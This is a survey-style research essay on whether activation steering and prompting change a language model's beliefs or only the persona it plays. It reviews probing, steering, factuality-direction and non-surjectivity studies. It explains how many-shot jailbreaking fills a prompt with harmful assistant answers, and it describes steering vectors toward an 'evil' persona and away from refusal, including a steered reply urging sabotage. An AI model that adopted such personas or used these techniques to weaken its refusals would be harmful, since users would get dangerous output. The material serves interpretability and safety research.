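Yes-or-no questionnaires reveal little about how beliefs relate to each other. *Stories in Space*, a May 2026 follow-up by Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and interrupted it after every sentence to ask how happy the story was so far, from 0 to 10. It repeated this for sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. In one story, a boy falls down a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness ratings fell and then recovered, as the plot would suggest.

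The researchers trained linear probes on 2,500 stories to predict the ratings from activations recorded while the model was only reading, before anyone mentioned an emotion. On new stories, the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Emotions close together in the ratings were also close together in the activations (a correlation of 0.92), and the arrangement resembled one that psychologists had derived from people's ratings of emotion words. Steering changed the ratings, and the closer two emotions were in the arrangement, the more a vector for one tended to affect the other. A vector for sadness, for example, also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness.

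This supports the belief view in a way the questionnaires can't, because the ratings are about the story, not the model. The spread also looks somewhat like inference, since someone who became convinced that a story was sad would normally think it less happy. But it could equally arise because the vectors for related emotions overlap. No fact settles exactly how sad a story is, so these experiments can't show whether steering would make a model wrong about a definite fact. When the researchers used a probe's weights as the steering vector at a single layer, later layers canceled the effect, and they had to steer at a range of layers to change the answers, but difference-of-means vectors worked at a single layer.

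In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested one proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires a system to form beliefs, monitor them and choose its actions accordingly. They call an internal representation of a concept a belief if it arises in response to the input and guides what the model does next. They studied answers that are plainly right or wrong. A typical prompt says that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York, and then asks for the capital. "Paris" and "New York" compete while the model reasons toward an answer.

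To measure the competition, the researchers had a separate run of the same model complete the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", but replaced the activation for "x" with one from the reasoning. If the model went on to write about Paris, they counted that activation as containing Paris. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of activations that contain it. In both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the false answer was more dominant when the prompt asserted it than when the prompt mentioned New York in passing, and more dominant when the source was an encyclopedia than when it was an anonymous Reddit post. The model usually gave the answer that had dominated during its reasoning.

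The researchers then took an activation that contained the losing answer and added it back at intervals during the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. The balance of probability between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they amplified. Chance would give 50 percent. A shift counted even if it was too small to change the answer. The researchers also asked the models to sort their own dominance scores into low, medium and high after seeing 30 labeled cases. On factual questions, the models were right 42 to 54 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance.

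So the representations influence the answer, which partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use for beliefs. It is less clear that the representations are beliefs. A model has to represent New York to say "New York", whether it believes the claim, accepts it for the conversation or is playing along. The effects of the different prompts suggest acceptance. A source's reliability is evidence and an instruction mostly isn't, so a measure of belief should respond more to the source. But in Gemma, replacing the Reddit post with the encyclopedia moved the balance between the two answers by 0.18, while replacing an instruction to trust its own knowledge with one to treat the user as absolutely authoritative moved it by 0.49.

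### Whether a vector works like a prior

Bigelow and colleagues say steering changes the model's prior because it adds a constant to the log odds. A constant bias toward one answer would have the same effect, whatever the model believed. One way to distinguish a changed prior from a biased answer is to test how a steered model responds to new evidence.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, did this with coin tosses. They distinguish what a belief predicts from how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads, but one more toss should change the first person's estimate much more. The researchers made a steering vector from the difference between records with 75 percent heads and records with 25 percent. They added it once, at the end of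 a record of sixteen tosses, and then showed the model sixteen more tosses.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vector changed the prediction for the next toss about as much as a real difference in the record did, and sometimes more. After the sixteen new tosses, at most 12 percent of its effect remained in Llama and 24 percent in Qwen, compared with more than 40 percent for real records. A passage about a town library, with no tosses in it, left the effect in place, so the loss came from the new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues propose that these models keep no running total of their evidence and instead reconstruct it each time from the text, to which a vector adds nothing. The newer Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, retained the steered prediction at least as well as one based on a real record.

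Bigelow and colleagues kept their vectors on throughout, and the formula applies only in that case. When Li, Wu and colleagues did the same, the vector added a constant to the log odds in Llama-3.1-8B, as the formula predicts, but in Qwen3.8-27B the amount grew as new tosses came in. The comparison with a prior therefore holds for some models while the vector is on. In the two smaller models, the effect of applying the vector once was much less durable than a belief based on evidence.

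### Belief about the world or about a role

The larger difficulty is that the belief that changes may be about the speaker rather than the world. Suppose a prompt contains forty answers that a callous person would give. Someone filling in the forty-first would have excellent evidence that it will be callous too, and would be right to become more confident about what the speaker is like. But she would have no reason to change her own opinion of other people, because the answers are no evidence that other people exist to be used.

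The questionnaires ask whether the model would say something, so they measure the probability that this speaker would agree with a statement, not the probability that the statement is true. The formula treats this probability of agreement as the model's belief in the concept. The steering vectors came from the same material. Each is the average difference in activations between giving the persona's answer to a question and giving the opposite answer. Such a vector could change the model's expectation about who is speaking without changing its view of the world.

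*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as values and style, that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. Working out the persona makes the rest of the text easier to predict, so language models plausibly keep track of it. Several researchers have therefore suggested that training on large amounts of text teaches models to simulate the people who wrote it. If so, "belief in a concept" would often mean belief about which character to be.

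That could still be a real belief, though an odd one, because it is partly self-fulfilling. When a model settles on a character for its next answer, the answer itself helps to make the belief true. A reader who decides that a novel's narrator is a liar has no such influence and can be wrong. The model's state partly resembles what Cohen called acceptance, a policy about what to say and do, although the model need not have chosen it.

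Although the relabeling task doesn't involve personas, it still doesn't show whether the model's beliefs have changed. A model that calls bad financial news "positive" after a hundred such examples has learned how the prompt uses the word, but it may not have concluded that falling profits are good. A vector that produces the same labels may only make the model more likely to follow an unusual convention.

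The coin experiments come closer to separating the two kinds of belief, because Li, Wu and colleagues measured each model's view of the coin in two ways. They recorded the probability of heads as the next item in the sequence, and they asked directly how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. In Qwen3-8B, steering in opposite directions changed the direct estimate by at most 5 tosses in a hundred, against 21 for real records with different proportions of heads. The vector had changed how the model would continue the text much more than what it reported about the coin. In Qwen3.8-27B the vector changed the estimate by up to 18 tosses, against 33 for real records, so steering can affect both. (Llama's estimates barely responded even to real records, and its result says little either way.)

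A belief about the world should also affect many kinds of answer. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief by giving it the same case, such as a patient who might have kidney disease, with 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. If a vector changed the model's belief about a patient, its estimates, decisions and bets should shift together. The persona experiments recorded only one kind of answer. Smolin and Wilder also ask whether a belief belongs to the model as a whole, to a single run of it or to the persona it has adopted. They found that beliefs changed as the model reasoned, which is a reason to attribute some of them to the run. Bigelow and colleagues may have measured something real that belongs to the persona.

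Another way to check whether steering changes belief is to test whether the model uses the steered value in later computation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a model to update a hidden value step by step. When they edited the value in the activations, the model usually applied the next step to the edited value, and changing that step changed the result accordingly. Persona questionnaires can't show this, because no later step depends on the answer.

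### What the account explains even so

The formula is useful whichever kind of belief it describes. It explains why prompts and vectors can substitute for each other, and it gives the number of examples a vector replaces. In the worked example, a vector at strength 1 replaces 48 of the 64 examples. The formula also accounts for some earlier results. In the corrigibility test by Panickssery and colleagues, a vector and a system prompt together had a stronger effect than either alone. Adding their separate effects to the default in log odds gives a combined probability of 0.93, which matches the observed figure. Adding the gains in probability instead would give 1.05, which is impossible. This is a single case, and it involved an instruction instead of examples.

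The same vector can therefore also look powerful or useless depending on how probable the behavior was before steering. If the log odds of a behavior are −10, a vector that adds 2 leaves it so improbable that an experimenter would probably see no change. If the log odds are −1, the same vector would make the behavior more likely than not. So a failed steering experiment may mean only that the behavior was very improbable to begin with.

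The account also applies to many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant behaving badly until the model does the same. The first few dozen examples might have almost no effect, so developers could conclude that the model is safe when it is close to the crossover. Bigelow and colleagues hope developers can use the formula to predict the crossover, including for steered models.

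## The view that steering and prompting change only the role being played

If steering changes a model's expectation about who is speaking, "belief" may be the wrong word for the result. On the role-play view, prompts and steering vectors affect which character a language model plays. An actor can switch from playing Hamlet to playing the Joker without changing her own beliefs. Likewise, any beliefs that change in the model's case are the character's, and the information the model acquired in training stays the same.

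### From improvisation to persona selection

The best-known version of this view is in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023). They wanted to use everyday psychological words about chatbots without treating chatbots as human. They compare a chatbot to an actor in improvised theater rather than one who has studied a part in advance. The model maintains a "superposition of simulacra", a probability distribution over all the characters who fit the conversation so far, and refines it as the conversation continues.

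*Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026), a survey of role-play views, discusses one of the original examples. Someone prompts a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, even though the model's weights encode the true values. The chatbot behaves like a dishonest seller, but on this view the dishonest intention belongs to the seller it plays, not to the model. Human actors have their own opinions apart from their roles, but Shanahan and colleagues denied that language models do, describing their behavior as "role play all the way down". According to Berger and Dung, Shanahan has since suggested that some chatbots may be best understood in terms of beliefs and intentions.

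Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, developed the idea into an account of training. After a model has learned to simulate many characters by predicting text, developers train it on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". In the persona selection model, each conversation is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and it raises the probability of characters who would have given that reply relative to others. Training still leaves a distribution over characters, which the prompt narrows further. This would explain many-shot jailbreaking, because a long run of harmful answers in the prompt is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant does whatever people ask. The reasoning matches the Bayesian account of Bigelow and colleagues, except that the hypothesis is always about the speaker.

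This view can explain some results that would make little sense as changes of belief about the world. For example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to claim that the United States has 38 states. Archaic bird names are good evidence that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century, when 38 would have been a reasonable answer, but they are no evidence about how many states there are.

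Marks and colleagues also cite steering experiments. Some internal features respond to sycophantic or sarcastic people in ordinary text, and adding these features to the activations makes the Assistant sycophantic or sarcastic too. Another study found an "Assistant axis", a direction that seems to encode the model's identity as an AI assistant. Steering away from the Assistant end made models appear to forget that they were AI assistants. The same axis exists in models without assistant training, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. So at least some vectors move a model among characters it could already play.

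Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but risky to attribute them to the underlying model. Suppose a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may be mistaken too. The same two explanations are possible when a steered model says something false, and on the role-play view the first is correct.

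That comparison assumes that there is an author. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is an agent with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system running a simulation, and the characters are the only agents. In the second case, there is no agent behind the character to hold a different belief. The weights could still contain the correct boiling point, but only as stored information.

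### Playing a character and realizing one

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the role-play view understates what the Assistant is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if an appropriate scheme for interpreting its behavior would count it as believing *p*. This definition leaves open whether the system really believes anything. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment. Chalmers attributes a chatbot's quasi-beliefs to a "thread", the series of computations linked by the history of one conversation.

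Chalmers distinguishes role-playing a character from realizing it. In an online debate reproduced in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he wrote that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." Berger and Dung explain that the difference depends on how persistent the behavior is. If a model always does what the character would do, describing it as a performer predicts its behavior no better than describing it as the character, and the model then has the character's quasi-beliefs.

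Jack Lindsey, one of the creators of the persona selection model, replied with a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth. A model can continue Kennedy's lines much as it continues the Assistant's, but it sounds odd to say that it realizes Kennedy. Lindsey asked what makes the Assistant different. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* offers an answer based on what happens when the model acts. A model that took itself for Kennedy would soon run into trouble, because it can't sign a check and knows far more programming languages than he would have. If it takes itself for an AI assistant, it finds users and software tools where it expects them, so its picture of itself is fairly accurate, and further training on practical tasks would tend to favor that picture.

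Others doubt that even the Assistant's attitudes are stable enough to count as beliefs. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that prompting a model to act as a villain immediately inverts its quasi-beliefs, so they would be better called context-dependent predictions. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends the view that personas are fictional characters the model generates, partly because it is hard to see how training would give the model a persona's mental states.

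Persistence is a useful test for prompts. The prompt produced a role if a user can talk the model out of it with one remark, and something closer to a quasi-belief if nothing the user tries has any effect. The test is harder to apply to steering. If an experimenter leaves a vector on for a whole conversation, the character may be very persistent, at least partly because the experimenter is adding the vector again at every token.

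### A factuality direction that reverses

Behavior alone may not show whether a model has kept the facts separate from the role it is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues, including Shanahan, examined the model's internal activations instead, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They assembled yes/no questions with settled answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They presented each question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" filled in as the model's answer. They then recorded the activation at the answer and fitted a logistic regression to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. This gave them a "factuality" direction that they could apply to any answer, including one the model would never choose.

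In their first test, a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, and in one the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun. On new questions, Gemma then gave the true answer 11.8 percent of the time, down from 99 percent. The factuality direction also reversed, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

Gemma had presumably not lost its knowledge of science in three exchanges. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction tracked which answer was appropriate to give, which normally coincides with the truth because developers train models to answer truthfully. So they refitted it with an opposite-day version of every training question added and the answers labeled by what is actually true. The new direction therefore had to distinguish true answers from false ones whether or not the model was playing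 the game.

To summarize the results for a set of questions, they computed a margin. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the direction's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the correct and incorrect answers to question $q_i$, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

Suppose the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the incorrect one −1. The question then adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −2 and −1, the question adds −1, because the direction now ranks the incorrect answer higher. Lowering both scores equally does not change the margin, which is helpful because one conversation in the study made all answers look somewhat less factual.

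The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explained the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. At the start of the consciousness conversation, for example, denying subjective experience scored as more factual along the direction than claiming to have it. By the end, the claim scored higher. The share of Gemma's answers that were correct changed too.

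| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is the more convincing of the two because the correct answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. The reversal appeared in nearly all the layers where the researchers could read factuality reliably, starting about a third of the way through the network. It also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but somewhat weaker change, and the 4B version showed little. This could be an effect of size, or the smallest model may make poorer use of a long context. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers reproduced the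 opposite-day reversal but couldn't test the rest, because the model was unreliable on the harder questions even without a prior conversation.

### Why the reversal looks like a role

Lampinen and colleagues argue that the model is playing a role, and that its knowledge or beliefs haven't fundamentally changed. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming that they are conscious and the other denying it. The factuality scores swung back and forth as Gemma processed each side's lines. A person weighing the two cases might change her mind once or twice, but she would be unlikely to change it every time the speaker changed.

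A change of role could also undo much of the shift. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user reveals that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticizes them. This moved the scores for chakra questions much of the way back toward the correct answers, but the margin stayed negative. The replayed conversations also suggest a change of role, since Gemma's representations changed in much the same way whether or not it had written the lines.

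Steering had less predictable effects. This experiment used a separate direction, fitted to the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "yes". With no conversation beforehand, steering along it made the model more likely to say yes to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to say no. The effect didn't reverse in the consciousness conversation. A vector that works in one long conversation may therefore have the opposite effect in another. The reversal is also hard to reconcile with the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which a vector adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains, so its effect shouldn't change sign.

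### Open fiction and a part the model slips into

If conversations change only the role a model plays, we might expect a story to do the same. Lampinen and colleagues had the user ask for a science-fiction story, supplied one as the model's reply, and then tested the factuality direction. The scores hardly moved after a story about a civilization inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested, but still much less than in the conversation about consciousness.

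The role-play view can account for this. In the story, the Assistant is the author, and an author can write about people inside the sun without believing in them. In the conversation, the Assistant makes the claims, so they become evidence about what this Assistant thinks. But the result also suggests that "role-play" covers two things. After the story, the model behaved like someone who keeps the premises of a game separate from their beliefs, as philosophers say people do when they pretend. After the chakras conversation, the refitted direction no longer separated claims that fit the role from the facts. A model that has slipped into a role in this way may be more like a character who believes what she says than an actor who knows she is reciting lines.

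Opposite day complicates the comparison because it is openly a pretense, yet it completely reversed the original direction. The effect may depend on whether the pretense is still going on when the model is questioned. Opposite day applies to the model's next answer, whereas a story is over once the model has told it. Unlike the conversations, the stories were openly fictional and had already ended. To separate these two differences, researchers could ask a model to play a conscious machine, make clear that this is a game, and question it while the game continues.

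The original facts may also have remained in the model. On opposite day, the researchers could still fit a direction that picked out the true answers. They left the long conversations out of the fitting, so a different direction might have recovered the correct answers about chakras too. And because they measured factuality after the answer was in the text, they couldn't check whether the model uses this direction to choose what to say.

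Even a perfect probe might not show whether a model believes something or is only playing a character who does. Berger and Dung point out that a good role-player would need an internal representation of what its character believes, and nobody has an obvious way to distinguish this from a representation of what the model itself believes. The same difficulty applies to truth probes on models playing historical figures.

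### How a model could keep a supposed fact apart from a real one

One possible mechanism is a separate "router" that selects between someone's belief and reality, as in the experiments by Steele and colleagues. Their models read texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

The researchers found the router at the last token of the question. There they inserted a small component of the activations from another text, which described someone's belief about a different object in a third color. The models never named the third color, as they would have if the component had carried a color. They named the color Anna believed the cup to be, even when the question was a neutral "The cup is", which they normally completed with the real color. Inserting a component from a text about reality made the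 models name the real color. Both interventions worked in every case in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models.

The models also rely on these components when nobody interferes. Removing the belief component from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96 percent to zero, and removing the reality component reduced its accuracy on questions about reality from 100 percent to 2 percent. Removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same arrangement handles fictional and counterfactual statements.

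With such a mechanism, an experimenter could make a model say that the red cup is blue in two ways. She could overwrite "red" with "blue", which resembles a change of belief, since the model would then give the wrong color even when asked about the real cup. Or she could leave both colors alone and switch the model to reporting Anna's, which resembles a change of role, since "red" would still be available. The swings during the scripted argument look more like switching, because the scores recovered each time the skeptical speaker returned.

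Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of this amounts to belief. Their texts were also much simpler than a long conversation. They contained both colors, while the chakras conversation contained only the mistaken claims, so the correct answers had to come from the weights. The same switch may not control whether the model repeats a claim from the conversation or recalls an answer from training. Inserting the reality component late in the conversation would be one way to test this. If the correct answers about chakras came back, the conversation would have changed what the model reports and left its knowledge in place. If they didn't, the model might have lost access to them, or this switch might not control what it recalls from training.

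## The view that steering produces a state no prompt can produce

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that steering almost never produces an activation that a prompt could also produce. They conclude that steering and prompting work differently inside the model even when the replies look alike. If steering gave a model a belief or a role that text could also give it, we might expect some prompt to produce the same internal state. So if they are right, a steered model might be in a state that is neither a belief nor a role, at least as these arise from reading text.

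### Isolated points and the gaps between them

A function is surjective if each element of its target set is the output for some input. Doubling is not surjective on the whole numbers, for example, because no whole number doubles to 7. The function here takes a prompt and returns the activation at a given layer and token, and the question is whether any prompt makes it return a steered activation.

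A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, each from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Activations lie in a continuous space, so prompts can reach only isolated points in it, with gaps between them. Similarly, if you start at 3 and add a number drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of landing exactly on another whole number is zero. Mishra and colleagues begin by proving that adding a random steering vector "almost surely" produces a state no prompt can reach, meaning that it does so with probability one.

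Real steering vectors aren't random, because experimenters compute them from the model's own activations. The number line shows why this could matter. Suppose the positive examples are 5 and 8, which average 6.5, and the negative examples are 2 and 3, which average 2.5. The difference of means is 4, and adding 4 to 3 gives 7, another whole number. So the proof has to show that adding a steering vector computed this way to an activation a prompt can produce doesn't give another such activation.

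To do this, Mishra and colleagues treat the match as a function of the model's weights, $\Theta$. Let $r(\Theta)$ be the activation that the steered run computes just before the vector $v(\Theta)$ is added, and $r'(\Theta)$ the activation from some other prompt. The squared distance between the steered activation and the other prompt's activation is

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'(\Theta) - (r(\Theta) + v(\Theta)) \rVert^2,$$

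which is zero only if they match. In a transformer with smooth components, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. A function like this is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as $x^2 - 4$ is zero at only two points on a line. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights where $g$ isn't zero. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings, in one case by switching off so much of the network that an activation depends only on its position in the text. It follows that randomly chosen weights almost surely give no match. To extend this to trained models, they rely on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation and that ordinary training preserves this property.

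The result for difference-of-means vectors requires at least two texts in each contrasting set. With only one pair, the vector is one text's activation minus the other's, so adding it to the second text's activation at strength 1 gives exactly the first text's activation. But even a vector built to force a match at one token almost surely fails at the next. Attention heads there also read the earlier tokens, which still come from two different texts, so a match would require a vector of a different size or direction.

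### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They used one vector that affects whether a model refuses harmful requests and another for an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

The main tool was SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so SipIt works through the prompt in order. It tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. It recovered the prompts from unsteered activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

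The researchers then made the algorithm choose the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. This usually returned the original prompt, sometimes with a small error. One prompt asked for advice on getting ahead quickly in a career. When steered toward the evil persona, Llama told the user to sabotage anyone holding them back and not to waste time on mediocre people. The algorithm recovered the original question word for word. Without steering, Llama answered it with advice to set clear goals and build a network. Stronger steering didn't bring the activations closer to those of other tokens.

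SipIt searches only prompts of the same length, so the researchers also tried longer ones. They put up to 64 examples of requests with steered replies before a test request. In Llama, 32 or more examples began to change the model's behavior in the same direction as the refusal vector, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In Qwen, Gemma and a compressed version of Llama, adding examples also increased the distance, but only slightly.

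In a smaller test, the researchers put a steered reply in the prompt and told Llama to copy it. Llama copied it word for word, but its activations didn't match those of the steered run. The researchers also tried "soft" prompts, which are short sequences of vectors that need not correspond to real tokens. Soft prompts also failed to reproduce the steered replies, although the theorems don't apply to them.

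### How much an exact match matters

Almost any disturbance fails the theorem's test, which requires an exact match with an activation that some prompt produces. Even a vector at a millionth of its usual strength, too weak to change a word of the reply, produces an activation that no prompt matches exactly. In practice, unsteered activations can also fail to match exactly, because processing prompts in batches introduces small numerical differences. The researchers got exact matches when they ran prompts one at a time, but this was too slow for a full search. In the batched search, they counted an unsteered activation as a match if one token came roughly ten times closer than the next best. They leave open whether some prompt comes close to a steered activation.

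The result about different prompts also limits what the theorem can show about belief. "Is Lyon in France?" and "Is Lyon a French city?" almost surely produce different activations. If every such difference meant a difference in belief, rewording a question would change what the model believes. A difference in activations matters here only if it affects the rest of the computation.

The searches support this view less than they seem to. Steering changed even the first token's activation. Without steering, that activation can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary, somewhat over 100,000 in some models. SipIt's failure to match it rules out matching prompts of the same length, but not close matches from longer ones. The experiment with examples used longer prompts, but length can change activations for reasons unrelated to the behavior, because attention heads have much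 more text to attend to. Its only baseline was the request with no examples. Equally long prompts with irrelevant examples would have shown how much of the distance came from length alone.

Distance is also a poor guide to what an activation does. In the career example, the prompt with activations nearest the steered ones was the original question, which produced the opposite kind of advice. Activations that are far apart can have the same effect. The truth probe in the toy example used only the first number, so a prompt that produced (4, 30) would get the same score as the steered sentence at (4, 2).

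The theorem doesn't refute the Bayesian account of Bigelow and colleagues, though Mishra and colleagues suggest it might. They are right that there may be no set of examples that reproduces the steered activations. But the Bayesian formula predicts only the log odds of a concept, which is a single number, and infinitely many activations can give the same number.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions, including difference-of-means vectors, move activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless if the next step ignores the change. For example, if that step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ to the activation $h$ has no effect when $Wv = 0$, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. But an unnatural activation can switch on a "hidden pathway", a part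 of the network that stays inactive on ordinary inputs of that kind.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that sorts inputs into two classes. It has three units and answers "A" if any of them is active. One of the units computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The inputs in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those in class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This unit outputs zero for all four. The difference of means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two units remain inactive, so the network answers "A" only because of a unit that no real A input activates. With the second B input, the same vector produces the answer "A" by activating a unit that one of the A inputs also activates. An experimenter could not tell these two cases apart from the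 answers alone.

Grant and colleagues also extended this network to use context. The vector produced the intended answer in some contexts, but in others it made the network choose a third class that the context alone would not have produced. Similarly, a steering vector could seem to make a language model accept one claim while changing its other behavior for unrelated reasons. Researchers have no general method for distinguishing harmful cases from harmless ones. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known answers to check a method against.

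### Translating a prompt into steering

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied how a prompt changes activations and whether adding a vector can produce the same change. They ran the same texts or images through a model under two different prompts. For example, they used 1,920 short stories and asked for either the topic of each story or the emotion it expressed. They then looked for a single rule to convert the activations under one prompt into those under the other. The simplest rule adds the same vector to every activation, as steering does. A more flexible rule, called an affine map, replaces each activation $h$ with $Mh + b$, where the matrix $M$ can stretch, rotate and mix the dimensions before the vector $b$ is added.

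Across six models and six datasets, the fixed vector accounted for the largest share of the change. But it moves every story by the same amount, so it can't change the stories' positions relative to each other. The prompts did change these positions. When the question was about emotion, stories that shared an emotion moved closer together. The affine map was the simplest rule that nearly reproduced the new arrangement. When the researchers inserted the transformed activations at one layer, the fixed vector shifted the model's answers substantially toward those it gave under the second prompt, and the more flexible rules shifted them further. A prompt of this kind seems to act like a steering vector plus some rearrangement. However, these prompts changed the question, not what the model was supposed to take as true.

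Heyman and Vandeputte treat a prompt as a form of steering. They measured the difference between a token's activations with and without the prompt, and adding that difference back as a vector reproduces the prompt's effect exactly. The vector is different for each token and layer, whereas the theorems of Mishra and colleagues apply to one vector added everywhere. The gap in those theorems therefore comes from using the same vector for every token, and more flexible steering can close it. The practical question is how simple steering can be while still coming close to a prompt.

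Heyman and Vandeputte's answer keeps a fixed direction $z$ but lets the strength vary from token to token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + c).$$

The function $\lambda$ works like a small probe that sets the steering strength based on the activation. To train the method for a given trait, they combined 20 questions with five instructions that call for the trait, sampled ten replies to each combination, and kept the coherent ones that showed the trait. Then they adjusted $z$, $w$ and $c$ so that the steered activations, computed without the instruction, came as close as possible to the prompted ones. One version steers at a single layer and another at every layer.

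They tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate). A language model scored how strongly the replies showed each trait. The comparison below uses steering strengths at which the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained imitation, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
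| Trained imitation, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Trained imitation with constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The imitation at every layer did slightly better than prompting in the two Llama models and clearly better in Qwen. Varying the strength helped a lot when the method steered at a single layer, but less when it could steer at every layer.

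The internal comparison is more relevant to whether steering produces an alien state. If $\Delta_P$ is the change that the prompt makes to an activation and $\Delta_S$ the change that steering makes, the relative error is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_P - \Delta_S \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_P \rVert}.$$

The error is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 for no steering. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering toward sycophancy at every layer brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, by this measure, than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did from layer 10 onward. When the researchers steered at only one layer, the error rose above 1 at that layer, so the activations there were less like prompted ones than they would have been without steering. The error then fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that the model partly corrects an unnatural activation as it processes it. Other models and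 traits showed similar trends.

This is good evidence that steering doesn't have to produce a state far from any prompted one, although simple vectors often seem to do so at the layer where the experimenter adds them. It doesn't show that the two states are functionally the same, because a small remaining difference could activate a hidden pathway. The imitation also works less well for instructions about the format of a reply, which Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7 percent of the time with a prompt and 71.3 percent with the version trained to match activations at every layer. Some of these instructions specified a number, such as how many sections to write, and the method had no way to represent that number.

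### Steering one token and stopping

Zhu and Zhu showed that steering one existing token can stand in for an added prompt token, at least for a single attention head. This works because different sets of numbers can have the same weighted average. Suppose a head reads two tokens, one with value 4 and one with value 2, and gives each a weight of 1. A prompt then adds a third token with value 8 and weight 2. The output becomes

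$$\frac{1 \times 4 + 1 \times 2 + 2 \times 8}{1 + 1 + 2} = 5.5.$$

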